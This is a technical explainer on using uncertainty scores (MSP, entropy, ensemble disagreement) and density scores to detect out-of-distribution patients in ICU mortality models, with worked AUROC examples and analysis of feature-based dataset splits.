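# Detecting out-of-distribution data with uncertainty scores: domain splits, feature-based splits and what their AUROC results show

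## Detecting a shifted domain from a model's uncertainty

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a predictive model's training data. For example, a model might use data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to estimate the probability that the patient will die in hospital. If the model was trained only on patients admitted for scheduled treatment and the unit starts to receive emergency patients, it will still return a probability for each of them. The staff would like some sign that they should trust these probabilities less than usual.

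A model's own uncertainty is the obvious candidate for a sign that the domain has shifted. A predicted risk of 48% leaves much more doubt about the outcome than one of 3%. An uncertainty score turns such outputs into one number meant to be higher when the prediction is less reliable. If a model trained on planned admissions tends to give emergency patients higher scores, the score can warn of the shift. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, simulated this case with records from a Boston hospital. They left one type of admission out of training, then compared the model's uncertainty on the left-out patients and on ordinary test patients. They expected a good score to be higher for the left-out group, because a model is unlikely to be reliable for patients barely represented in its training data.

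### New patients, same two outcomes

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. In tests like the hospital one, the OOD data usually come from a domain that the researchers held back from training. A domain is a source or subpopulation of data, such as a hospital, a state or an age group. "Distribution" here means the joint distribution P(X, Y) of the inputs X (the measurements) and the labels Y (died or survived). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts test data as OOD whenever this joint distribution differs from the one in training.

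This makes OOD status depend on where a patient comes from. An emergency patient whose measurements match those of a planned patient is still OOD, although nothing in the record shows this. So no detector can perfectly separate domains that overlap.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X). The strict definition, given in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, also requires P(Y | X) to stay the same. For example, emergency patients might have lower blood pressure on average, but two patients with identical measurements would have the same risk of dying however they were admitted. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) use the term more loosely, for any difference between input distributions, with no condition on the labels. They acknowledge in a footnote that other authors use it more narrowly, including Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) in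 *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, but say that the narrower usage does not apply in their setting.

The looser definition seems right for hospital records. A low score on the Glasgow coma scale, one of the variables in these datasets, may reflect sedation after a planned operation but a head injury in an emergency, so the same score can go with a different prognosis. Under strict covariate shift, a model that had perfectly learned how measurements relate to risk would still be right about the emergency patients. In practice, the only difficulty would be a shortage of similar cases to learn from. If the relation itself can change, the model can be wrong even about patients whose measurements closely resemble its training data. No score computed from the inputs and the model's outputs can reveal that kind of error, because finding it requires outcomes that nobody has observed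 yet.

Label proportions can shift too. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats label shift as mostly a by-product of how people curate datasets, through reweighting or mislabelling, and leaves it aside. That may be fair for image collections, but it is harder to accept for a hospital, where one would expect emergency patients to die more often than those with planned admissions.

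Much of the research on OOD detection concerns the arrival of new classes, usually called semantic shift, rather than a change of domain. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the difference with a vision system shown a bicycle, a category missing from its training, and one shown familiar categories at night. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines semantic shift as a change in which the new data and the training data share no labels, but *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* defines it through the relationship between inputs and targets. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts a new hospital or a new style of picture as covariate shift.

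Of the two kinds of shift, a new domain and a new class, only a new domain is realistic for the mortality model. Ulmer and colleagues point out that experimenters often train a classifier on handwritten digits and test it on pictures of clothing, but that a new class is very unlikely to appear in a binary clinical task. A patient either dies in hospital or leaves it alive. A digit classifier cannot label a picture of a shirt correctly, so flagging the picture loses no correct prediction. The mortality model may well predict an emergency patient's outcome correctly, so flagging that patient could mean discarding a correct prediction.

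### Scores computed from the predictions

The simplest scores need one predicted distribution over the classes. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the most likely class, and a low value counts as high uncertainty:

MSP(x) = max over classes c of p(c | x)

Predictive entropy uses the whole distribution:

H(x) = − Σ p(c | x) log₂ p(c | x), summed over the classes c

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, it is 1 bit at a predicted risk of 0.5 and falls to 0 bits as the risk approaches 0 or 1. The choice between the two scores makes no difference to detection in this case, because both depend only on how far the predicted risk is from 0.5 and so rank patients in the same order.

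Other scores need several predictions for the same patient. Meijerink and colleagues got them from an ensemble of five small neural networks, which they trained on the same data with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Write p₁, …, p_K for the members' predicted risks of death and p̄ for their mean. The standard deviation measures how far the members disagree:

SD(x) = √[ (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)² ]

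Mutual information measures disagreement in bits, as the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members' own predictions:

MI(x) = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

Suppose the five members give an emergency patient risks of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The mean is 0.3, so the more likely class is survival and MSP is 0.7. The entropy of the mean is −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7, or 0.88 bits. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.26; dividing by five and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.23. The members' own entropies are 0.47, 0.47, 0.72, 0.97 and 0.88 bits. Subtracting their mean, 0.70, from the entropy of the mean gives a mutual information of 0.18 bits. By comparison, all five members give a second patient a risk of 0.3.

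| | Members disagree | Members agree |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Mean risk | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| MSP | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Standard deviation | 0.23 | 0 |
| Mean entropy of the members | 0.70 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.18 bits | 0 bits |

MSP and entropy assign the two patients the same uncertainty, while the other two scores separate them. People care about this separation because of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

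Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that more data of the same kind cannot reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while nothing can settle the toss in advance. In the entropy formula, the members' mean entropy represents the aleatoric part and the mutual information represents the epistemic part, and the two add up to the total. As far as anyone can tell, the patient on whom the members agree has a risk of about 30%, but the training data don't settle whether the other patient's risk is 10% or 70%.

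On this reading, an unfamiliar domain should raise the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Where training records are sparse, they constrain the networks only weakly, so differently initialised networks can make different predictions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that ordinary training yields a probability without any information about how well founded it is, so the output of a single network captures only aleatoric uncertainty.

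The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty isn't fixed, because it depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly once a second is added. Likewise, a blood test missing from a patient's records could resolve doubt that seemed irreducible. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to estimate separately in practice. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, report that an earlier benchmark paper found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two estimates and presented this as evidence that both capture the same thing. Paplhám and colleagues don't fully accept that inference. On an image dataset with about fifty human labels per picture, they could compute reference values for both kinds of uncertainty, and these correlate at 0.87, so inputs with high aleatoric uncertainty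 may simply tend to have high epistemic uncertainty too.

A more basic difficulty with detecting a shift this way is that the uncertainty estimate assumes no shift has happened. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with their coin example. We can estimate a coin's bias from a run of tosses and put an interval around the estimate. The interval is a fair measure of epistemic uncertainty as long as the coin stays the same, but if someone swaps the coin, it gives no information about the new coin's bias. Similarly, the members of an ensemble trained on planned admissions disagree on cases where that data leaves the answer open, and emergency patients are not guaranteed to be among those cases.

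### Scores that measure novelty directly

Uncertainty scores are usually compared with density and distance scores, which ignore the model's prediction and measure how unusual an input is or how far it lies from the training data. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Because it is trained only on the training data, it should rebuild the records of familiar patients well and those of unusual patients badly. The score is the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original record and the rebuilt one. Meijerink and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which is a probabilistic version. Ulmer and colleagues used a plain autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis, a simple density model that gives each patient a log-probability.

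The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input x lies from the training mean μ, taking into account the covariance matrix Σ of the features:

d(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

The covariance matters because features can be correlated. Suppose systolic and diastolic blood pressure, each scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, have a correlation of 0.8. A patient at +1.5 on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.6 from the mean. A patient at +1.5 on one and −1.5 on the other has a distance of 4.7, although neither reading is more extreme than the first patient's. This is useful for detecting clinical shifts, which according to Ulmer and colleagues tend to appear as new combinations of variables more than as a jump in one of them. Nearest-neighbour scores don't assume that the data form a single cluster around one mean. They use the distance from x to its closest, or k-th closest, training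 example.

Theory partly favours density scores over uncertainty scores for detecting a new domain. Paplhám and colleagues explain why the best possible score for telling two domains apart is the density ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), the density of the input in the new domain over its density in the old one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis testing, guarantees that no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The ratio doesn't depend on labels or predictions, so a model's uncertainty about whether a patient will live can detect a new domain only as far as it happens to rise and fall with the ratio. A density score estimates the ratio's denominator, but not its numerator, because no data from the new domain is available at training time. It therefore detects rare inputs even when the outcome is clear, as it may be for an extremely sick patient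 with an unusual record.

### Ranking old patients against new ones

Comparing such scores requires a measure that works for bits, probabilities and distances alike. The standard one dates back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate it. They train a classifier on one dataset, compute a score for held-out examples of that dataset and for examples of another, and treat the score as a classifier of ID against OOD. They used MSP as the baseline score. Both intensive-care papers adopted this procedure.

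The result is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of OOD inputs that the score flags against the share of ID inputs that it flags by mistake. The area under it equals the probability that the score ranks a random OOD sample above a random ID sample, with ties counting one half:

AUROC = P(s_ood > s_id) + ½ P(s_ood = s_id)

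For small samples, one can calculate the AUROC by counting pairs by hand. Suppose three planned patients have entropies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three emergency patients have entropies of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The emergency patient at 0.4 has higher entropy than two of the planned patients, which counts as 2 pairs. The one at 0.6 has higher entropy than two and ties with the third, which counts as 2.5 because a tie is worth half. The one at 0.9 has higher entropy than all three, which counts as 3. The total is 7.5 out of 9 pairs, an AUROC of 0.83.

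An AUROC of 1 means that every new patient gets a higher uncertainty score than every familiar one, so some threshold separates the groups without error. At 0.5, the score orders pairs of new and familiar patients no better than chance. Below 0.5, familiar patients tend to score higher. At 0.2, for example, the familiar patient has the higher uncertainty in four pairs out of five, so an alarm based on high uncertainty would tend to miss the new patients it should flag. Reversing the sign of the score would turn 0.2 into 0.8, but a hospital would have to know beforehand whether the next shift will raise or lower uncertainty. High values also need careful interpretation, because a new group can produce one merely by containing more borderline cases.

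Papers on mortality models often report two AUROCs that are easy to confuse, one for predicting death and one for OOD detection. In *Trust Issues*, most models reach an AUROC of about 0.85 for predicting death on the Boston records, which measures how well predicted risk separates patients who died from those who survived. The AUROC for OOD detection measures how well uncertainty separates new patients from familiar ones, and a model that predicts death well can still do badly at this.

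AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their level. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. That confidence was unwarranted, but real digits usually got even higher probabilities, so the AUROC was 0.90. They also tested new domains with the task unchanged, which is closer to the hospital case. For a classifier trained on film reviews, the AUROC was 0.95 against reviews of other products and 0.94 against snippets by professional critics. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, it was 0.80 against tweets but only 0.61 against weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose.

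A ward that installs an alarm has to pick one threshold, but AUROC averages over all of them. Many papers therefore also report the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95% (FPR at 95% TPR). With OOD as the positive class, as in Paplhám and colleagues, this is the share of ID inputs that the score flags when the threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs. A lower rate is better. In the example of six patients, catching at least 95% of the emergency patients means catching all three, which takes a threshold of 0.4. One of the three planned patients scores above that, so the rate is 33%.

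Some papers instead treat ID data as the positive class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a detector called ODIN, sets its threshold to accept 95% of the ID images, and the false positives are the OOD images it also accepts. The paper reports that ODIN reduces the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. For the six patients, accepting all the planned ones means accepting every entropy up to 0.6. This also accepts two of the three emergency patients, a false positive rate of 67%. Both calculations use the same scores and give the same AUROC, 0.83.

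## How a dataset is split on the value of one feature

A feature-based split divides one dataset into an ID part and an OOD part by the value of a single variable. For a mortality model, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a variable and a value or threshold, such as "older than 70".
2. Remove every patient in that group.
3. Divide the remaining patients at random into training, validation and test sets, and train the model on the training set.
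4. Compute the uncertainty score for each patient in the ID test set and in the removed group.
5. Compute the AUROC, with the removed patients as the positive class.

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients, of whom 6,000 are 70 or younger and 4,000 are older. Ulmer and colleagues put 70% of their records into training, 15% into validation and 15% into testing. Applied to the younger patients, those proportions give 4,200 records for training, 900 for tuning the model and 900 for the ID test set. All 4,000 older patients are OOD, so the AUROC is calculated over 900 × 4,000 = 3.6 million pairs. The ID test patients must be new to the model too, because networks are often more confident on their own training records, and using those records in the comparison could yield a high AUROC even if age made no difference.

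The same records allow the opposite test, with a model trained on the older patients:

| | Trained on 70 and under | Trained on over 70 |
|---|---|---|
| ID training set | 4,200 | 2,800 |
| ID validation set | 900 | 600 |
| ID test set | 900 | 600 |
| OOD group | 4,000 | 6,000 |

Reversing the split means training a second model on different people, so the second AUROC is not necessarily 1 minus the first. It would be if the model stayed the same and only the names of the groups were swapped. If the AUROC is 0.6 in one direction, it could be, for example, 0.6 or 0.3 in the other.

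Researchers also have to decide whether to split patients or hospital stays. The Boston dataset, MIMIC-III, yielded 21,139 stays from 18,094 patients in both 2020 studies. Splitting the stays by admission type would put a patient who had one planned and one emergency stay on both sides.

### Why researchers split one dataset

Meijerink and colleagues observe that it is easy to test an image classifier on a picture from another domain, but harder to run the same kind of test with tables, partly because the tables' columns have to match. Ulmer and colleagues wanted to test their Boston models on eICU, a collection of records from many American hospitals, so they kept only the 14 variables present in both datasets. Meijerink and colleagues had used 17 with the Boston data alone. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, paired eICU with a later version of the Boston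 data, MIMIC-IV. They took 14 measurements from eICU, but only nine of these were also on their list for MIMIC-IV. Splitting a single dataset avoids this loss because both groups have the same columns.

The other advantage is that the groups can represent situations that might happen in a hospital. Besides splitting by admission type, Meijerink and colleagues removed patients with a particular diagnosis to simulate a ward that starts to receive an unfamiliar illness. They also removed an ethnic group or one sex to simulate a model built without those patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues give the example that a model developed mostly on young people might not be fully reliable for the elderly. They call such groups near-OOD and patients from a different dataset far-OOD.

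Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, turned this practice into guidelines, using records from an Amsterdam hospital. They distinguish static criteria, such as age or race, from dynamic ones, such as treatment, which can change during a stay, and they treat new diseases as a separate category. They also point out that most clinical studies exclude some patients at the outset, and that a researcher can use these as OOD patients without giving up any training data. The same trained detector can then score every excluded group. If too few patients were excluded, the researcher has to withhold a group from the training data and retrain the detector for each group tested.

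### Variable, threshold and direction

The variable used for the split determines how different the two groups are. Ulmer and colleagues chose their groups with the help of medical professionals, then checked each one with Welch's t-test, which tests whether two groups have the same mean. They report the percentage of features that differ at p < 0.01. This check is sensible, but it is a weak guide to whether a group can be detected. With 9,000 patients on each side, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations is enough for significance. If the feature is normally distributed, ranking patients by it would give an AUROC of only 0.51. The test also examines one feature at a time, so it misses groups that differ only in how their features combine.

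A numerical variable also needs a threshold. At a cut-off of 70, patients aged 69 and 71 fall on opposite sides although they may be nearly identical. An easier version of this test would train on patients under 60 and test on those over 80. In their experiment on length of stay, Zadorozhny and colleagues used several OOD groups instead of relying on one cut-off. Their ID data were patients on the last day of intensive care, and they grouped earlier days by the time left until discharge. They computed a separate AUROC for each group, and for most of their detectors, detection improved as patients got farther from discharge.

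Azizmalayeri and colleagues motivate their age split with a model trained on young patients and used on elderly ones, but their experiment reverses this by treating patients older than 70 as ID and younger ones as OOD. The direction matters because older patients probably die more often, so the experiment moves the model to easier cases, whereas the situation they describe would move it to harder ones.

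The direction of the split also changes how much data the model has to learn from. The figures below come from the group sizes and death rates that Meijerink and colleagues report for the Boston data. For the two diagnosis groups, the death rate among the remaining stays is calculated from their figures by subtraction.

| Removed group | Stays removed | Deaths among them | Stays left | Deaths among those left |
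|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency or urgent admissions | 18,299 | 14.8% | 2,840 | 3.4% |
| Elective (planned) admissions | 2,840 | 3.4% | 18,299 | 14.8% |
| Women | 9,510 | 13.5% | 11,629 | 13.0% |
| Acute or unspecified renal failure | 4,275 | 21.7% | 16,864 | 11.1% |
| Pancreatic disorders except diabetes | 319 | 14.1% | 20,820 | 13.2% |

If 70% of the remaining stays go into training, a model of planned admissions is trained on about 68 deaths and a model of emergency admissions on about 1,900. Meijerink and colleagues also weighted each death in training by the ratio of survivors to deaths, which would be about 28 for planned admissions and 6 for emergencies. So the two directions differ in sample size, death rate and effective training objective as well as type of patient. The split by sex has much less of this problem, because men and women died at nearly the same rate.

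A smaller OOD group makes the AUROC noisier without systematically raising or lowering it. For a score unrelated to the split, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.017 with the 319 pancreatic patients and an ID test set of about 3,200, so a result of 0.53 could easily be chance. One of the groups in the Amsterdam study had four patients, and with that few, such a score would give an AUROC anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8.

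### When the split variable is not an input

The meaning of the result depends most on whether the model receives the split variable as an input. Ulmer and colleagues derive their 588 inputs from 14 measurements: three blood pressure readings, four Glasgow coma scale scores, heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature, blood oxygen saturation, the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air, blood glucose and blood pH. Age, sex, ethnicity, admission type and diagnosis are not among them. The paper splits patients by each of these five variables, so all of its group splits use variables that the model does not have.

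Meijerink and colleagues do not name their 17 clinical variables. They computed six statistics over seven time windows for each variable, which accounts for all 714 of their inputs (17 × 6 × 7), so none of the inputs is an extra column for sex or admission type. Diagnosis could not have been a legitimate input anyway, because the hospital assigns diagnosis codes at the end of a stay and the model makes its prediction from the first 48 hours.

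Without the split variable's column, the shift affects the model's inputs only through features correlated with that variable. If the remaining inputs have the same distribution in both groups, so does any score computed from them, and the AUROC is 0.5 for any model. A correlation makes detection possible, but a weak one doesn't help much. Suppose age and systolic blood pressure are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, and a researcher splits the patients at the median age. If we pair patients from the two groups, ranking them by blood pressure would put the older patient first in about 64% of pairs. There is no particular reason to expect a model's uncertainty about death to rank patients in the same order.

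This version of the test is still useful because the reason for a shift is often missing from a patient's record. Zadorozhny and colleagues deliberately used it twice, treating patients on a ventilator as OOD in one test and patients on continuous hemofiltration, which takes over the work of the kidneys, in another. No input directly indicated either treatment, so a detector could only pick up the difference from the other measurements.

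The same paper also proposes a test that requires the split feature to be one of the detector's inputs. The researcher splits the data on one feature, such as heart rate, and trains a detector on the ID part. SHAP, a method that divides a model's output into contributions from its inputs, then measures how much that feature contributed to the novelty scores of the OOD patients. A detector does well if the feature ranks high. But the paper warns that the measured contribution can be divided among correlated features. A low rank could therefore mean that the detector found the same shift through a related measurement.

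It is less clear whether Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed the feature they split on. They list age, sex and ethnicity among their variables for eICU, and age, sex, admission type and first care unit for MIMIC-IV. These include every variable they split on, and they describe no preprocessing step that drops the relevant column. If the columns stayed in, the sex column was constant throughout training and the age column contained only values above 70.

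### Constant columns

Each split in a decision tree compares one column with a threshold. If every training patient is a woman, no threshold on the sex column can separate them, so the tree cannot use that column. It therefore gives a man the same prediction as a woman with the same measurements. The same is true of random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees. The shift can again affect these models' predictions only through features correlated with sex. This follows from how trees are built rather than from an experiment.

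In a neural network, the result depends on how the column is coded. Suppose the training patients are all women, coded as 0. The gradient for a first-layer weight on this column is the input times an error signal, so it is always zero and the data never change the weight. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) analysed this case in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Their example is the corner pixels of handwritten digits, which are black, with intensity zero, in every training image. They compare ordinary regularised training, which looks for a single best set of weights, with a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many sets drawn from a probability distribution. Regularisation penalises large weights, so the best value for a weight on a corner pixel is zero, and the network ignores that pixel even if it is bright in a test image. In the Bayesian network,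 these weights remain random draws from the prior, the distribution assumed before training, so a bright corner pixel is multiplied by random weights and disturbs the prediction.

Izmailov and colleagues tested convolutional networks on images of digits altered with fog or extra brightness. The accuracy of one type of Bayesian network fell to the level of random guessing, while an ensemble of ordinary networks stayed above 90%.

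The theory implies that a fully regularised network trained on women should ignore the new value of the sex feature when it is given data from men, but training may stop long before the network reaches that state. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained for ten epochs with AdamW, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, using batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.001. With 20,000 training patients, that is about 3,100 steps. If the weight decay was 0.01, a common default that the paper does not confirm, an unused weight would still have 97% of its random starting value. Each member of an ensemble starts from different random weights, so the new value would push their predictions in different directions, and standard deviation and mutual information would tend to rise. The ensemble would then detect men only because of leftover randomness, and stronger weight decay would remove the effect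 without changing the model's performance on its training domain.

Changing a single column, such as sex, may have too small an effect to notice. For eICU, six statistics over seven windows for 14 measurements, plus five fixed variables, make about 590 columns. If the inputs are independent and on the same scale, and the weights are of similar size, changing one column by one unit moves a first-layer activation by about 1/√590, or 4%, of its usual spread. An autoencoder can also miss the change. If the other columns add an average of 0.2 each to the squared reconstruction error, the total is about 118, and getting the sex column wrong by one unit adds less than 1%.

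If women instead have the value 1, the column acts as a second intercept, since it adds the same amount to every training patient's prediction. For example, a logistic regression might predict an average risk of 13%, which is a log-odds of −1.90. If the intercept and the new weight both start at zero, without regularisation, they receive identical gradients and each ends up at −0.95. A man has the value 0 in this column, so only the intercept is added to his prediction. His predicted risk is 28% when a woman with the same measurements would get 13%, and his entropy is 0.85 bits instead of 0.56. The score therefore appears to work as a detector of men. If the researcher codes women as 0 and men as 1, the weight stays at zero and the effect disappears.

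How the inputs are standardised can determine which case applies. Subtracting the mean of the ID training set turns its constant column into zeros. If the researcher instead standardises the whole dataset before splitting it, the column keeps a constant non-zero value and can act as an intercept. A hospital would learn little from either kind of result about whether the model recognises men as a new domain.

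### Truncated columns

After a split on age, the training data still contains a range of ages, but none above the threshold. A decision tree trained on patients aged up to 70 has no branching rule that separates ages above 70, so patients aged 71 and 95 get the same prediction and uncertainty score as a 70-year-old whose other measurements match theirs. In a forest of such trees, the predictions therefore differ no more from tree to tree at 95 than at 70.

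A linear model extrapolates instead. Suppose a logistic regression adds 0.04 to the log-odds of death per year of age. A patient with a predicted risk of 15% at 70 would have a risk of 32% at 95, and the entropy would rise from 0.61 to 0.91 bits. For a sicker patient with a risk of 60% at 70, the prediction would rise to 80% and the entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.72 bits, so the same extrapolation can raise or lower the model's uncertainty. A model trained on older patients with the same slope would reduce a risk of 15% at 70 to about 3% at 30, with an entropy of 0.22 bits, so it would be more confident about the younger patients even though they are out of distribution.

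Neural networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, behave more like the linear model than the tree. Such a network divides the input space into regions and applies a linear formula plus a constant in each. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains that the outermost region's formula continues indefinitely. The network therefore cannot follow a curve beyond its data. If the risk of death accelerates after 80, the predictions of a network trained on younger patients would eventually continue in a straight line, at least in log-odds.

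*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that these networks extrapolate well when the true relation is linear and the training data are diverse enough, for example by covering all directions around the origin. An age column cut off at 70 can still meet that condition because ages vary on both sides of the mean, but a constant column can't, because it has no variation from which to learn a slope.

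These results apply more firmly to inputs far from the training data than to slightly unusual ones. A 75-year-old is close to the training range, and the network's function may still bend between 75 and 95. Rocha and colleagues also caution that the 2020 theorem covers only ReLU and does not automatically extend to the smoother activations in common use. So for an age split, one can predict exactly how a tree behaves beyond the threshold, but only roughly how a network does.

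### A new value and a new configuration

Splitting a dataset by age can also change the distribution of other features. Older patients may have higher blood pressure, for example, and a split keeps each patient's real measurements together. This makes it more realistic than multiplying one feature by a constant, which leaves every other column unchanged. For instance, Ulmer and colleagues give the model a total coma scale score and the three part scores that add up to it. The sum holds for real patients of any age, but multiplying only the total produces records that no patient could have.

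The split is still narrower than most real changes, which tend to bring what Ulmer and colleagues call "a new configuration of covariates". They give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when patients arrived with combinations of symptoms that earlier training data might not have contained. If a researcher removes everyone over 70 from one hospital's records, the younger and older patients still share the same staff, devices and treatment protocols. A move to another hospital can change all of these at once, even for patients whose age is well represented in training.

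## What determines the AUROC on a feature-based split

An AUROC of 0.52 on an age split could mean that older patients' records look very different from younger patients' but the model's uncertainty scores don't reflect the difference. It could also mean that the two groups' records look nearly the same without the age column, so no score could do much better. An AUROC of 0.65 could reflect either unfamiliar patients or a larger share of borderline cases. Researchers can separate these explanations with a few extra measurements, mostly on data they already have.

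### Overlap sets a ceiling

The total variation distance t measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. *Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures* (2018) rewrites it as one minus the probability mass that the distributions share:

t = ½ ∫ |p_ood(x) − p_id(x)| dx = 1 − ∫ min(p_ood(x), p_id(x)) dx

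Suppose each record contains only a yes-or-no entry for fever, which is "yes" for 60% of OOD patients and 40% of ID patients. The two distributions overlap by 0.4 on "yes" and 0.4 on "no", so t = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the groups are equally large, anyone guessing which group a record came from will be wrong at least ½(1 − t) of the time, which is 40% here.

The same distance limits the AUROC. At any threshold, a score flags some set of records, and t is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions can give to one set. The true positive rate (the share of OOD patients flagged) therefore exceeds the false positive rate u (the share of ID patients flagged) by at most t, and it can't exceed 1. The AUROC is the area under the true positive rate as u goes from 0 to 1. The limit u + t reaches 1 at u = 1 − t and stays there, so:

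AUROC ≤ ∫₀^(1−t) (u + t) du + t = (1 − t²)/2 + t = 1/2 + t − t²/2

With t = 0.2, no score can have an AUROC above 0.68. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this bound to telling machine-written text from human text and credits it to earlier work, but the proof does not depend on the data being text.

The same argument applied to the reversed score gives a lower limit, so with t = 0.2 every AUROC lies between 0.32 and 0.68. An AUROC far below 0.5 is therefore evidence that the groups differ. For example, an AUROC of 0.2 requires t to be at least 0.37.

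Often no score can reach this ceiling. Chakraborty and colleagues claim that the likelihood ratio (the density ratio that gives the best possible detector) attains it for any two distributions, but in general it does so at only one threshold, not for the whole area under the curve. In the fever example, the best possible score is whether the patient has a fever. It ranks the OOD patient higher in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and ties in 48%, so its AUROC is 0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.60. A score could reach the ceiling of 0.68 only if 20% of the patients in each group had records that no patient in the other group could have, and the rest were indistinguishable.

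However, the best score can't do worse than in the fever example. Its ROC curve passes through a point t above the diagonal and never falls below the straight lines from that point to the ends of the diagonal, so the area under it is at least 1/2 + t/2.

| Total variation distance t | Best possible AUROC, at least | Best possible AUROC, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
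| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

These limits depend on which inputs the score can use. If a researcher splits on age and leaves age among the inputs, no record could belong to both groups, so t and the ceiling are both 1, however similar the patients are otherwise.

### A domain classifier as a control

Nobody knows t for real patients, but a domain classifier can give a lower bound on it. The researcher labels ID patients 0 and OOD patients 1, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and computes its AUROC on patients it wasn't trained on. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, explain that this gives a lower bound because no classifier can have a higher expected AUROC than the likelihood ratio. They developed the method to check whether a model's predicted probabilities match real labels, but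 this part of the argument holds for any two samples.

The bound fails if the classifier is trained and tested on the same patients, because a flexible classifier can memorise them. Chen and Lei found that splitting the data in half works well in practice. For the invented hospital with 900 ID test patients and 4,000 older patients, that leaves 450 and 2,000 for testing, and the AUROC of a classifier that performs at chance then has a standard error of about 0.015. Chen and Lei also propose cross-fitting, which trains the classifier several times and tests it each time on a different held-out part of the data, so that every patient is tested once.

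Participants in Kaggle's machine-learning competitions call training a domain classifier "adversarial validation" and use it to find features that differ between the training data and the data used for the leaderboard, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). That paper measures the classifier by its AUROC instead of its accuracy, so the groups don't need to be the same size. On a feature-based split with 900 younger patients and 4,000 older ones, a classifier that always answers "older" has an accuracy of 82%.

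Medical statisticians call a classifier that predicts which of two samples a patient came from a membership model. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* uses one to check how closely two samples of patients are related, and interprets an AUROC near 0.5 as a sign that they are similar. The model's inputs include the patients' outcomes as well as the predictors. A control for OOD detection must exclude the outcomes, because an uncertainty score can't use them either.

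Suppose a model's uncertainty gives an AUROC of 0.52. If a domain classifier with the same inputs reaches 0.85, the groups differ considerably and the uncertainty score misses most of the difference. If several kinds of domain classifier stay around 0.54, there is probably little to detect, although a better classifier might still find more. The domain classifier's AUROC indicates how different the groups are. An uncertainty score with a lower AUROC isn't necessarily bad, because the classifier learns from labelled OOD patients that a detector in use would not have.

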